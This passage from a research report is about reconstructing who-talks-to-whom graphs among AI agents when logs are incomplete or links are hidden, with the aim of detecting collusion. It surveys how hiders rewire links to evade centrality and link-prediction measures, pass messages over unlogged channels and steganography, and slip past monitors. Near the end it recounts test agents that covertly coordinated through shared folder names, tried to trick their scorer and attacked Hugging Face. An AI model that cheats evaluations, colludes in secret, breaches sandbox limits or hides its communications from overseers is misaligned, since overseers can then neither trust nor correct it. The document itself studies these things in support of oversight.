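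The number of links per agent is harder to correct. In a random 30% sample of agents, if a link is visible only when both ends are sampled, a sampled agent with ten links shows about three, and one with two links shows none 49% of the time. In a scale-free network, the number of agents with $d$ links is proportional to a fixed power of $d$, so a few hubs have far more links than the other agents. *Subnets of Scale-Free Networks Are Not Scale-Free* (Stumpf, Wiuf and May, 2005) shows that a random sample of such a network does not keep this pattern. For example, if the number of agents is proportional to $d^{-2.5}$, agents with one link are 5.7 times as common as agents with two, but in a random 30% sample they appear to be 8.1 times as common.

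*Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data* (Levina, Priesemann and Zierenberg, 2022) describes a check that needs no further data. The analyst takes progressively smaller random samples of the observed network and tracks how the distribution of links changes. If the network is scale-free, a single rescaling should make the distributions from all the samples coincide. An overseer could similarly remove random agents from its log to find out which measurements are sensitive to missing agents.

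Missing log entries can also create false links. If the log keeps only 30% of writes to a shared store, the write that a reader saw is missing 70% of the time, and the join of reads to writes links the read to an older write. If a different agent overwrites the item each time, up to 70% of the links from this join would name the wrong writer. The overseer can catch these mistakes if each read and write carries a version number.

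### Loss that follows a pattern

*Missing data in multiplex networks* (2014) gives the usual classification of missing data. Data are missing completely at random if the chance of loss doesn't depend on the data at all. They are, confusingly, called "missing at random" if the chance of loss depends only on things the analyst has recorded. For example, if an operator logs half of all messages but only a tenth of reads from the memory store, the overseer can correct for the difference by giving each logged read more weight. Data are missing not at random if the chance of loss depends on the missing information itself, as when agents move their most sensitive exchanges to a channel that nobody logs. Reweighting the remaining records can't correct for this without outside knowledge.

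Selection by route is common because following requests is a natural way to map a system. Early maps of the internet relied on traceroute, a program that lists the machines on the route from one computer to another. Shortest routes from a single starting point never form a triangle, since each link leads one step further away. If each destination also has only one fixed route, the routes form a tree, which for 1,000 agents has 999 links. If the real graph has 2,000 links, the map misses at least half of them. Links near the starting point lie on many routes and almost always appear, so agents there look better connected than agents further out. Lakhina and colleagues showed in 2003 that routes from a few sources can make a random graph without hubs look as if hubs dominate it. An overseer who follows every request outward from one planning agent could make the same mistake.

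An overseer who sees only one company's agents has a different problem, which Levina and colleagues call window sampling. They illustrate it with a computer model in which activity spreads across a grid in bursts called avalanches. The distribution of avalanche sizes kept roughly its true shape when they watched a random set of cells, but when they watched a compact window with the same number of cells, it had false peaks at that number and its multiples. By analogy, a company that studies how errors spread could mistake the size of its own fleet for the natural size of a cascade, and a longer record wouldn't remove this bias.

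An observation window can exclude much of a network. Kossinets's *Effects of missing data in social networks* describes a study of romantic relationships at a large urban high school, where more than half of the relationships that pupils reported were with people who didn't attend the school. The researchers' map of the school's network left these relationships out.

Selecting agents by activity or by suspicion favours well-connected ones. Suppose 900 agents have two links each and 100 busy agents have 20 each. The busy agents are 10% of the population but hold 53% of all link ends, so following a random link leads to a busy agent more than half the time. An investigator who starts from a suspect and follows its contacts, a method called snowball sampling, will therefore collect mostly busy agents.

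The suspect will also look more central than it is. If every agent has ten links, and the investigator logs the suspect and all its contacts but only 30% of the other agents, the suspect will show ten links and a typical logged agent elsewhere will show about three. The investigator could mistake this difference for confirmation of the suspicion, when it only reflects where the logging was done.

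Leaving out a whole channel can also make groups look both more isolated and more tightly knit than they are. Kossinets treats a social network as people who meet in contexts such as jobs, clubs and events, much as agents meet in channels. In one of his examples, three contexts connect seven people: the first brings together A, B and C; the second C, D and E; and the third D, E, F and G. People who share a context are linked, which gives 11 links and a clustering coefficient of 0.69. If a researcher overlooks the second context, the network splits into two separate groups, each with all its members linked to one another, and the coefficient rises to 1.

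Kossinets found errors in the same direction in a much larger coauthorship network of scientists. Omitting contexts or limiting the number of contexts per person inflated clustering, while failing to get answers from some people lowered it. If groups in an agent graph look unusually tight, an overseer should therefore check for a missing channel before concluding that they are.

### Recovering links when some agents are hidden

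Hidden agents also complicate influence estimates, because they affect how visible agents behave. Several results show that an overseer can still recover the links among visible agents, but only if the population behaves in particular ways.

Matta and Sayed (2017), in *Consistent Tomography under Partial Observations over Adaptive Networks*, study agents that repeatedly average their neighbours' values and add some new data of their own. Agent $i$'s value at step $n$ is

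$$y_i(n)=\sum_j a_{ij}\,y_j(n-1)+\mu\,x_i(n),$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to $j$, $x_i$ is the new data, and $\mu$ is a small number that sets how much the new data count. The weights in each row add up to $1-\mu$.

An overseer that can see every agent can calculate all the weights exactly. Let $R_0$ be the matrix of correlations between agents' values at the same step, and $R_1$ the matrix of correlations between each agent's value and the others' values one step earlier. The weight matrix is then $A=R_1R_0^{-1}$, which is the Granger regression with all agents included at once. If some agents are hidden, the overseer has only the visible parts of $R_0$ and $R_1$, and using those in the same formula gives the wrong weights.

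In a small example, agents X and Y never use each other's values, but both use those of a hidden agent H. X and Y each give a weight of 0.6 to their own last value and 0.3 to H's, and H gives 0.3 to each agent's last value, including its own. The formula then gives a false link of strength 0.11 between X and Y, more than a third as strong as the real links to H.

Matta and Sayed prove that for symmetric weights these errors are never negative, and that the errors in each row add up to at most $1-\mu$. That limit alone doesn't rule out false links. If each agent has ten neighbours and $\mu$ is 0.1, a typical weight is about 0.08, so the limit allows 11 false links of that strength per agent. But in a large random network, the total error spreads over so many pairs that each pair's error is small. As the network grows, the estimates for linked and unlinked pairs separate into two clusters,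 whatever fixed share of agents is visible.

The proof requires that:

- agents combine values linearly, with the same weight in both directions;
- every pair of agents is equally likely to have a link;
- the graph is sparse but connected;
- the overseer knows the correlations exactly, which in practice means a very long record.

Even then, because unlinked pairs vastly outnumber linked ones in a sparse graph, a tiny share of mistakes among them could exceed the number of real links. *Graph Learning over Partially Observed Diffusion Networks* (Matta, Santos and Sayed, 2019) solves this problem for networks in which all agents have similar numbers of links, and extends the result to dense networks. Its results do not cover a population with one planner and hundreds of workers. Its simulations also show that simpler measures, such as the correlation one time step apart, can outperform the Granger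 formula when some agents are hidden, although the Granger formula is exact when all agents are visible.

The choice of method can matter more than the amount of data. In *Reconstructing Network Structures from Partial Measurements*, Tyloo, Delabays and Jacquod (2021) simulated 100 coupled units and measured only ten. A standard method, which inverts the matrix of correlations between the units' positions, linked all ten units to each other and overstated the strengths of the links by up to a factor of three. Their own method recovered the correct links and strengths from correlations between the units' velocities, which reveal each link without inverting a matrix. It works when the links are symmetric and the units stay close to a stable equilibrium under weak, rapidly changing noise.

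Finding the hidden agents themselves takes stronger assumptions. Tyloo (2026), in *Network Reconstruction in Consensus Algorithms with Hidden Agents*, considers visible followers and hidden leaders that influence each other. He writes the followers' next values in terms of their own past:

$$x(t+1)\approx B\,x(t)+CD\,x(t-1)+CED\,x(t-2)+\text{noise}.$$

$B$ holds the direct links between followers, $C$ the leaders' influence on followers, $D$ the followers' influence on leaders, and $E$ the leaders' influence on themselves and each other. An effect that passes through a leader arrives at least one step later than a direct effect, so the overseer can separate the two. Stopping after three terms works best when the leaders' past states quickly stop affecting their later ones.

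With one hidden leader, the overseer can recover everything. Each follower's weights add up to 1, so if its weights on visible agents add up to only 0.85, the leader must account for the other 0.15. With several leaders, different combinations of $C$, $D$ and $E$ produce the same products and therefore the same behaviour. Tyloo removes this ambiguity by assuming that influence between leaders and followers is symmetric and that no two leaders share a follower. His main example has nine followers and one leader and uses 500,000 time steps. An overseer of language-model agents would rarely have a record that long, and the influences on an agent need not add up to a known total.

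In *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) use training data instead of assumptions about the dynamics. Their method learns to reconstruct the paths of hidden objects from those of visible ones, infers the links, and uses them to improve the reconstruction. They tested it on simulated springs, charged particles and oscillators, always with five visible objects. Guessing would identify the type of link correctly about half the time. The last column gives the accuracy of an older method that ignores hidden objects.

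| System | Hidden objects | Links between visible objects | Links from visible to hidden | Links between hidden objects | Visible links, older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 2 | 98.9% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 76.1% |
| Springs | 5 | 93.1% | 75.9% | 57.0% | 68.8% |
| Charged particles | 2 | 74.9% | 60.7% | 53.2% | 66.8% |
| Charged particles | 5 | 66.6% | 54.7% | 51.7% | 59.0% |
| Oscillators | 2 | 86.7% | 74.7% | 55.3% | 72.3% |
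| Oscillators | 5 | 68.5% | 58.6% | 51.6% | 58.3% |

The gain on visible links is large, but the method could infer almost nothing about links between hidden objects except in the spring system. It also required data on the hidden objects during training. When Gong and colleagues removed that supervision, accuracy on visible links in the spring system fell to 50% with four or five hidden objects.

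The method also needs the correct number of hidden objects. When Gong and colleagues had it choose a number from zero to five, it was right at least 83% of the time for springs, but only 24.7% of the time with five hidden oscillators. They then trained it on springs with two hidden objects and added three more that it did not account for. Accuracy on visible links dropped from 98.9% to 77.1%, barely above the 76.1% of the method that ignores hidden objects. This is the most worrying result for an overseer, who will seldom know how many agents are missing.

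All these results come from systems with simple, stable rules. Language-model agents are less regular, and one can ignore another for a week and then copy it exactly. The results therefore show what is possible under good conditions, and an overseer would have to test any such method on its own agents by hiding some of them.

### Private influence behind public statements

An overseer may see every agent and still miss part of what each one does. *Inferring Private Network Structure from Public Opinions in Two Layer Opinion Dynamics* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) models agents that have a private opinion and express a public one. Other agents' public statements affect both, possibly in different ways, so an agent can publicly agree with another whose statements push its private opinion in the opposite direction. The overseer sees all the public statements but not the private opinions.

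The public record leaves at most two explanations for each agent. The second swaps how strongly the agent's private opinion persists with how strongly its public opinion persists, which can reverse the sign of a private influence. However, a correct explanation must also fit the first three public statements, which usually rules out the wrong one. Wu and colleagues prove that if every agent stays partly anchored to its initial private opinion, a single sufficiently long, noise-free record identifies the private network for almost every starting point.

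The exceptions are narrow. In the paper's two-agent example, the private influence of agent 2 on agent 1 is −0.60 in one network and +0.31 in the other. If agent 1's initial public and private opinions are in the ratio 11 to 21, the two networks produce identical public statements at every update. If its initial public opinion is 0.2 away from the value that gives this ratio, the public statements predicted by the two networks differ by 0.025 at the second update.

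The ambiguity is wider in practice than in the proof. By the same formula, a starting point only 0.02 away from the ratio produces a difference of 0.0025, which would disappear in a log rounded to two decimal places. Noise has a similar effect. In simulations with 50 agents and 400 short records, the F1 score for private links was 0.96 with noise equal to 1% of the normal variation in opinions, and it fell faster at 2% and 5%. The method also requires observations of every agent, so it doesn't help when some are hidden.

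### A probability for each link

Since an overseer can't avoid missing and false links, it is better to give each link a probability than to declare it present or absent. Newman (2017), in *Network structure from rich but noisy data*, gives a simple model for doing this. It has three numbers:

- the link rate $\rho$, the share of all pairs that really have a link;
- the hit rate $\alpha$, the chance that one measurement detects a real link;
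- the false-alarm rate $\beta$, again for one measurement.

If the overseer measures a pair $N$ times and sees a link $E$ times, the probability that the link is real is

$$Q=\frac{\rho\,\alpha^{E}(1-\alpha)^{N-E}}{\rho\,\alpha^{E}(1-\alpha)^{N-E}+(1-\rho)\,\beta^{E}(1-\beta)^{N-E}}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the link exists and produces these measurements. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the link doesn't exist and some or all of the measurements are false alarms.

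A system of 1,000 agents has 999,000 ordered pairs, so if 2,000 of them are directed links, $\rho$ is about 0.002. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, measuring every pair once detects 1,800 of the real links and reports 9,970 false ones, so a reported link is real only 15% of the time. A second, independent measurement confirms 1,620 of the real links but repeats only about 100 of the false ones, so a link reported both times is real 94% of the time.

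If the second measurement doesn't find the link, the probability that it is real falls from 15% to 1.8%, because the 360 real links that appear only once are mixed with almost 20,000 false ones. Undirected links have half as many possible pairs, which raises the probability to 27% after one detection and 97% after a second.

Missing records also weaken the evidence for the links that do appear. If each measurement detects only 30% of real links, as when the log keeps 30% of messages and each pair exchanges one, a link detected once has a 6% probability of being real, and a link detected twice has a 64% probability.

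The overseer doesn't need to know the three rates beforehand. Newman's method starts with rough guesses, calculates $Q$ for every pair, and uses these probabilities to re-estimate the rates. The new hit rate, for example, is the share of positive measurements among pairs with a link, weighting each pair by its $Q$. The method repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. It can separate hits from false alarms because real links tend to turn up repeatedly. With three unknown rates, it needs at least three measurements of each pair.

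Newman tested the model on data from 96 students whose phones recorded when they were near each other on eight Wednesdays. He estimated that on any one day the phones detected 42% of real connections and recorded a false link for only 0.43% of unconnected pairs, yet 23% of the links observed that day were false. The probability of a real social connection was below 10% for pairs seen together on only one of the eight days and above 90% for pairs seen together on two or more.

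In a second test, students at a US high school named their friends, and Newman gave each student their own hit and false-alarm rates. About one in three reported friendships were false by the model's estimate. Individual rates would suit agents whose operators keep logs of different quality.

The model also handles missing measurements correctly. If nobody measured a pair, $N$ and $E$ are both 0 and $Q$ equals the link rate. If the overseer measured the pair eight times without seeing a link, $Q$ is much lower. An overseer can only distinguish these cases if it records what it logged as well as what it found. In the marketplace, the absence of F→E from the graph would be little evidence that the link didn't exist, because no log covered the scratch folder.

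Once every pair has a probability, the overseer can calculate other properties of the graph without first deciding which links to keep. For example, the expected number of links is the sum of the probabilities. After a single measurement in the example above, keeping only links above 50% would leave an empty graph, although 1,800 of the reported links are real. Uncertainty also builds up along a path. If three independent links in a row each have a 94% probability of being real, the probability that the whole path is real is about 83%.

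### When sightings are not independent

The jump from 15% to 94% depends on the two measurements making independent errors, which they often don't. Two detectors that read the same log will repeat its errors, and a parser that assigns a message to the wrong agent once will probably do so again. A shared cause is worse, since two agents that read the same data feed will look linked every time the overseer tests them. A similar problem could arise with Newman's students, because two strangers who took the same Wednesday class would be near each other every week.

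The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the two measurements have a correlation of $c$, both among linked pairs and among unlinked ones. The chance that both report the same false link is then

$$\beta^2+c\,\beta(1-\beta),$$

and the chance that both detect a real one is the same expression with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. In the example with 1,000 agents, this gives:

| Correlation between measurements | Probability that a link seen twice is real |
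|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.39 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 15% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two models' errors removes most of the certainty that a link both report is real, because coincidental false alarms are so rare that a few with a common cause outnumber them. The errors of Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39. If the errors of two models that read agent logs were that correlated, a link both reported would more likely be false than real.

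An overseer can therefore learn more from a second measurement that fails for different reasons than from repeating the first several times. *Estimating network structure from unreliable measurements* (2018) combines several measurement techniques, none very reliable, into one estimate. For agents, a message log and a replay with the message deleted would make a good pair, because a shared data feed is unlikely to cause errors in the replay, and an agent's random behavior can't cause errors in the log.

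### Using the structure of the graph

Newman's model starts every pair at the same link rate. Real populations usually have groups, and *Structural inference for uncertain networks* (2015) shows that taking groups into account gives better link probabilities. Suppose the 1,000 agents work in 20 teams of 50, and 1,600 of the 2,000 links are within teams. The link rate is then 3.3% within teams and 0.04% between them. With the same detector as before, a link seen once has a 75% probability of being real if it is within a team and 3.7% if it is between teams.

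A network's structure can also partly replace repeated measurements. *Missing and spurious interactions and the reconstruction of complex networks* (2010) uses a single noisy network to find groups of nodes with similar patterns of links. A missing link between two groups that are otherwise densely connected is suspicious, as is a lone link between two groups that have no others. The method detected both missing and false links in test networks to which the researchers had added random errors, but they did not test errors that follow a pattern.

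Peixoto's *Reconstructing Networks with Unknown and Heterogeneous Errors* (2018) combines this idea with an explicit error model. It lets error rates differ between pairs and can estimate them from the network's structure when each pair has been measured only once. Links are not independent in such a model, so multiplying their probabilities can give the wrong probability for a path or group. Instead, the analyst draws many whole graphs from the model and counts how often the path or group appears. *Uncertainty quantification and posterior sampling for network reconstruction* (2025) covers sampling graphs inferred from behaviour alone, which needs different computational techniques from correcting a noisy or incomplete record.

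These methods may miss collusion because they treat a link as more believable if it fits the usual pattern, and colluding agents may have links that don't. D and E work for rival shops, so a model that had learned that rivals rarely interact would classify a single observation of D→E as a probable error.

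## Links that agents hide on purpose

Colluding agents may also try not to leave a record of their interactions. This is worse than losing records at random, because the missing links are mostly the ones the overseer is looking for. An error model fitted to ordinary records can be accurate on average and still be wrong about those links.

In the earlier system of 1,000 agents with 2,000 directed links, one measurement detects 90% of linked pairs and gives a false alarm for 1% of unlinked ones. Suppose 20 of the links use a channel that the detector doesn't cover, so it reports those pairs only at the 1% false-alarm rate. A single measurement still finds 89% of all links, but only 1% of the hidden 20. Newman's method can't identify this gap from the data, because a pair whose link is never detected looks the same as an unlinked pair. If three measurements find nothing, his formula lowers the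 probability of a link from 0.2% to about 0.0002%. For two agents that would use the hidden channel, the three measurements provide no information, so the probability should stay at 0.2%, nearly 1,000 times the estimate.

### What a few changed links can hide

Agents can mislead an overseer by choosing which links to have, even when every link is on record. *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2016) assumes a seeker who sees the whole network and ranks people by three standard measures of centrality. Degree counts a person's contacts, closeness measures how short the paths to everyone else are, and betweenness measures how often the person lies on the shortest path between two others. A person trying to escape notice can add or remove a limited number of links and needs to know only the nearby part of the network.

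The researchers tested this on terrorist networks, fragments of social media networks and artificial networks, with two to four link changes per round. The hider's rank fell, and it fell further with more changes per round. Two rounds were enough to disguise the leading position of Mohamed Atta, a ringleader of the 9/11 attacks, in a published map of the attackers' network. The researchers also simulated how many people a message from the hider would reach. With four changes per round, that number held steady or grew in four of six combinations of network and simulation method.

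Hiding a relationship is a different problem, because the link is already missing from the seeker's records. The seeker can still look for it with link prediction, which scores every unlinked pair by how similar their positions in the network are. The simplest score counts shared contacts:

$$s(v,w)=|N(v)\cap N(w)|,$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s recorded contacts. In the marketplace, the overseer has records or permissions for the links A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D and D–E. The pairs A–D, C–D and B–E each share one contact, so they would top the list of suspected links, though none of them is real. E–F would score 0 because F has no recorded contacts at all.

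An agent hiding a link can change some of its other recorded contacts to lower the score that a link prediction algorithm gives the hidden link. Waniek, Zhou and colleagues (2018) tested this against nine scoring methods in *Attack Tolerance of Link Prediction Algorithms*. Their tests included a phone network of 248,763 people, where the hider could make only ten changes.

| What the hider conceals | What the seeker sees | Budget | Measured effect |
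|---|---|---|---|
| own importance | the whole network | 2 to 4 link changes per round | rank fell; reach held or grew in 4 of 6 cases at the largest budget |
| membership of a group | the whole network | about one link change per member | varied widely between seven group-finding algorithms |
| one relationship | every link except the hidden one | 10 link changes | removing links made the hidden one harder to find; adding links did little |

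In further simulations with 200 to 1,000 people, links were harder to hide in larger networks and easier in densely connected ones. This kind of hiding would therefore be harder in a large population of agents that rarely interact than in a small team in constant contact.

The researchers prove that finding the best set of changes is NP-complete for every version of these problems that they analysed, except lowering one's degree. No known algorithm therefore solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The best changes may also involve links far from the hider. But these results offer an overseer little protection, because simple rules that use only local knowledge produced all the effects in the table.

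Obscuring links also works in systems of AI agents. In November 2026, Cheung and colleagues published a defence that lowered the F1 score of the stronger of two layout-reconstruction methods from over 0.87 to 0.62.

Both methods read the agents' messages, whereas the seekers in the table above used only the pattern of links. Waniek and colleagues conclude that security work needs specialised tools that also consider what the nodes and links represent. For example, an overseer who knows that F schedules the inspections would have a reason to watch F regardless of its centrality.

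### What the hider gives up

Removing a link to hide a relationship usually means losing something useful, because most links exist for a reason. Adding links as camouflage is less disruptive, but in the phone network it hid the relationship much less well. Effective hiding therefore tends to require giving up working connections.

Criminologists call this the trade-off between efficiency and security. Manzi and Calderoni, in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, simulated drug-trafficking groups and found that efficient groups did better under light enforcement, while secretive ones were more likely to survive frequent arrests. Real groups also seem to adjust to arrests. Berlusconi (2021), in *Come at the king, you best not miss*, studied a trafficking network that police continued to monitor for a year after arresting a key member. The remaining members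 gave up some efficiency for security but kept working together.

Close monitoring therefore makes collusion less profitable even when it doesn't expose it. But evading monitoring probably hampers AI agents less than it hampers traffickers. A trafficker who drops a trusted contact may need years to replace the relationship, while an agent can send a thousand decoy messages in a minute and use a saved file to resume contact with an old partner.

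### What police records leave out

Investigators of organised crime have worked with deliberately hidden links for decades, and their files show how far the resulting graphs can be wrong.

*The Nature of Organized Crime Leadership* (Calderoni and Superchi, 2019) compared phone taps with records of meetings in four large investigations of the 'Ndrangheta, a mafia from southern Italy. The study identified leaders from direct evidence, such as recorded conversations about the hierarchy, rather than from their positions in the network. Of the 70 leaders, 16 (23%) were missing from the phone networks, including half the leaders in one investigation. All 70 appeared in the meeting networks, where leaders' betweenness was nearly 18 times that of other members. Leaders can delegate phone calls, but they have to attend certain meetings to keep their position.

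Two sources can give very different maps of the same group. *The Complexity of Crime Network Data* (Rostami and Mondani, 2015) mapped one Stockholm street gang from a police surveillance register and again from records of who was suspected of committing crimes together. The first map had 234 people and the second had 311, but only 64 people were in both. The two maps combined had 676 links, of which 48 appeared in both. The number of contacts each gang member had in one map was only weakly correlated with the number in the other (0.27). One of the gang's top leaders had the most contacts of any member in the crime records and none in the surveillance register. He may not have been hiding, however, since the police kept their most sensitive intelligence in separate registers.

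Records also shrink as a case moves through the courts. Berlusconi (2012), in *Do all the pieces matter?*, found 182 people in the wiretap records of one investigation, 146 in the arrest warrant and 89 in the judgment. The people who dropped out before the judgment had 1.1 contacts on average, while those who remained had 4.4. She then simulated this kind of loss on five criminal networks, removing poorly connected people more often than well-connected ones, and checked whether the person who ranked first in the reduced network was really first. The results for the largest network were:

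| Who ranks first in the reduced network | 5% of people removed | 50% of people removed |
|---|---|---|
| by degree: really first | 62% | 27% |
| by degree: really in the top three | 100% | 100% |
| by betweenness: really first | 28% | 5% |
| by betweenness: really in the top three | 93% | 86% |

An overseer could therefore trust such a ranking to find an important agent, but not to identify the most important one. Even finding an important agent depends on the central people staying in the record. The simulation removed mostly minor figures, but in the 'Ndrangheta it was the leaders who avoided the phone.

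Missing people generally distort a network graph more than missing or wrong links do. Ficara, Cavallaro and colleagues (2021), in *Criminal Networks Analysis in Missing Data scenarios through Graph Distances*, removed links and people at random from nine criminal networks. They concluded that the overall picture still holds when 10% of links are missing, but that missing even 2% of people can lead to serious misinterpretation. They measured the distance between the complete and reduced graphs, which shows how much the graph changed but not which mistakes an investigator would make.

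Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025), in *Garbage in Garbage out*, used incomplete data on four criminal networks to choose whom to arrest first, then measured how quickly those arrests shrank the largest connected part of the real network. With 20% of people missing from the data, even the leading ranking methods became much less effective. Wrong links reduced effectiveness much less, unless most people's records contained them. An overseer who shuts down agents in order of centrality would face the same problem if agents were missing from the inferred graph.

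Yeung and colleagues also rewired the networks deliberately. About 48 link changes could make arrests considerably less effective in networks built around a few central people. The same changes had almost no effect in decentralised networks, because those were already hard to break up.

All of this evidence comes from groups that the police caught. A group that hid well enough would not be in any of these datasets, so the true losses are probably larger.

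### When the content is unreadable

Agents may also exchange hidden information inside messages that the overseer can read. There is a general limit to detecting this. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that messages with hidden content and ordinary messages will fall into any given category. It is 0 if the two kinds of message are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any detector that reads only the text, the hit rate $\alpha$ and the false-alarm rate $\beta$ satisfy

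$$\alpha-\beta\le d.$$

If $d$ is 0, no detector can do better than chance, however much computing power it has. If $d$ is 0.02, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch at most 7% of the messages with hidden content. Long exchanges are riskier for the agents because small differences add up. Over 20 independent messages, the limit on the hit rate could rise as high as 45%.

Real monitors may not reach this limit, because they have only an approximate model of ordinary messages. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (October 2026) reported that, at a 5% false-alarm rate, 31 of 36 monitor set-ups caught fewer than half of the cases in which two agents in a public discussion had recognised each other as partners.

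The overseer can still observe who had access to what, when agents acted, how much they exchanged, and what changed as a result. Access is the most direct evidence. A record that F wrote a file to the scratch folder and E opened it would establish the contact link even if the file were unreadable. The amount exchanged is less useful when the secret is small. If an inspection falls on one of seven days, naming the day takes at most $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits, too few to notice in the size of any ordinary message.

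Effects are the hardest to hide, because E gains from the timetable only by acting on it. Suppose there is a one-half probability of an inspection each day, and E wants low prices on inspection days and high prices on the others. If E follows the timetable 90% of the time, it gets 80% of the possible advantage over guessing. The link carries 0.53 bits a day, as in the copying example, and a few dozen days of records should reveal it. If E follows the timetable only 55% of the time, detection takes roughly 1,000 days, but E gets only 10% of the advantage.

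This test works whatever channel E and F use, as long as the overseer thinks to compare E's prices with F's schedule. It doesn't prove that F leaked the timetable, because E might have noticed some other sign that an inspection was coming.

### How well the defences work

The most basic defence is a log that the agents cannot write to. If agents keep their own logs, they can omit entries or alter their transcripts later. A separate system prevents most of this if it records each event as it happens and numbers the entries so that gaps show. However, it protects only the events that reach it. The 'Ndrangheta leaders couldn't edit the police recordings, but 23% of them were missing from the phone networks because they stayed off the phone. A protected log also doesn't help when agents rearrange their real links, because it will record the misleading pattern.

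Several independent sources are better than one, but an overseer can easily overestimate what share of the links they reveal. When two sources miss links independently, a standard method estimates the total number of links by multiplying the two sources' counts and dividing by the number of links found by both. Suppose there are 2,000 links, of which 200 are hidden from both sources, and each source independently finds half of the other 1,800. Each source finds 900 links, and 450 appear in both. The estimate is $900\times900/450=1{,}800$, which leaves out the 200 hidden links. The overseer would conclude that the two sources together had found 75% of all links and had missed the rest by chance.

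The second source should therefore record something that the agents cannot avoid without giving up their goal, like the mafia leaders' meetings. For pricing agents, this would be their prices. Hiders can also plan for more than one source, and *Hiding in Multilayer Networks* (2019) extends the problem of evading centrality measures to networks with several layers of links.

Comparing the sources before merging them also helps. The Stockholm leader who was absent from the surveillance register ranked first by number of contacts in the crime records but only seventh in the merged network. An investigator who looked only at the merged network would have missed the discrepancy between the two sources.

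Closing unlogged routes leaves agents fewer ways to hide a link. Without the scratch folder, F would probably have needed a logged channel to pass the timetable to E. But the overseer has to find every unlogged route, because the colluders need only one. If a system has ten such routes and the overseer independently finds each with a probability of 90%, the chance of finding all ten is 35%. Some channels, such as the marketplace's public board, also have to stay open, and Anthropic's agents were able to collude using only a board like that.

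Finally, the overseer can replace average error rates, which describe links that nobody is trying to hide, with worst-case bounds. To use a bound, the overseer allows for every link that could exist on an unlogged route and checks whether the conclusion would still hold. Suppose agent X has ten recorded contacts and agent Y has seven, and all of X's possible contacts are on record. If Y shares an unlogged folder with two agents it has no recorded contact with, it has at most nine contacts, so X has more. If Y shares the folder with five such agents, it could have 12 contacts, so the overseer can't be sure which agent has more.

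Such bounds are useful only when there are few unlogged routes and few agents can use each one. If 20 agents can both read and write to a shared folder, any of the 380 directed links between them could exist. If all 1,000 agents in a system can do so, all 999,000 links are possible and the bound excludes nothing. The overseer also needs a reliable list of which agents can use each route, so permission records are valuable even though they are poor evidence of actual contact.

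When the bounds are too wide, a sensitivity test is a weaker alternative. *The Game is the Game* (2025), a study of shifting roles in criminal networks, randomly adds links that are likely to be missing, taking into account which people the police had wiretapped, and checks how much the ranking of key people changes. An overseer could do the same for agents with poor logs. The ranking is unreliable if it changes, but it may be wrong even if it doesn't, because the analyst has to guess which links are missing and colluding agents may have hidden different ones.

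## Reconstructions of real agent populations

Two real populations of AI agents provide messier records for testing these methods than simulations and laboratory groups do. One is the group of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for which investigators eventually had nearly all of the traces. The other is the agents on Moltbook, where outside researchers can see only what the site publishes.

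### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and some are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed other agents' activity in Artifactory, a store of software packages that they all shared. Any agent could create a folder there, and any other could read the folder's name. On 8 July an agent used a folder name to ask for help, and others soon replied in the same way.

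Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what happened next, and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. The agents mainly wanted to trick the program that would score them, which they wrongly believed would read their traces for signs of cheating. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to find information about the scorer there. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

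### From folder names to links

The part of Artifactory that served as the main board held about 20 million entries. Agents started their messages with "zz" so that they would appear first in reverse alphabetical order, which left investigators with 1.2 million entries to examine. A folder name holds little text, so agents split files across many entries. As a result, 87% of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of 5,855 files rather than messages, an average of 179 pieces per file. Counting every entry as a message would make an agent that shared one large file appear to have far more contact with others than an agent that gave a hundred orders. After reassembling the files, Wijk and colleagues had about 63,000 other messages.

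The board showed what agents wrote but not who read it, so the investigators turned to the agents' traces, of which they had about 1,300. They had GPT-5.6 Sol go through each trace in long stretches and pick out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read in each stretch. They then matched reads to writes, partly by distinctive strings in the text.

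Matching reads to writes produced about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, more than the board contained. Some messages were counted twice because their read and write hadn't been matched, and others never reached the board, for example because they were too long. The investigators counted a read only if the agent did something with the message, so their links leave out agents that read a message and ignored it. A link therefore indicates more than contact but less than influence.

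The model also rated each read from 1 to 5 by how much it changed what the reader did next. On the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the board's traffic concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but the share was about 90% among messages rated highly important. The rating is a language model's judgement of a trace. Testing it would require rerunning an agent without the message, which the investigators couldn't do because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident.

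The investigators also had to reconstruct the time of each step, because the traces recorded only roughly when each agent started and stopped. They looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and spaced the steps between those moments evenly. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 of the known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy in stretches of a trace that have few of them.

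Even 12 seconds is long on a board that received a message every six seconds on average, so sorting by time alone would often put neighbouring events in the wrong order. Matching by content avoids much of this problem.

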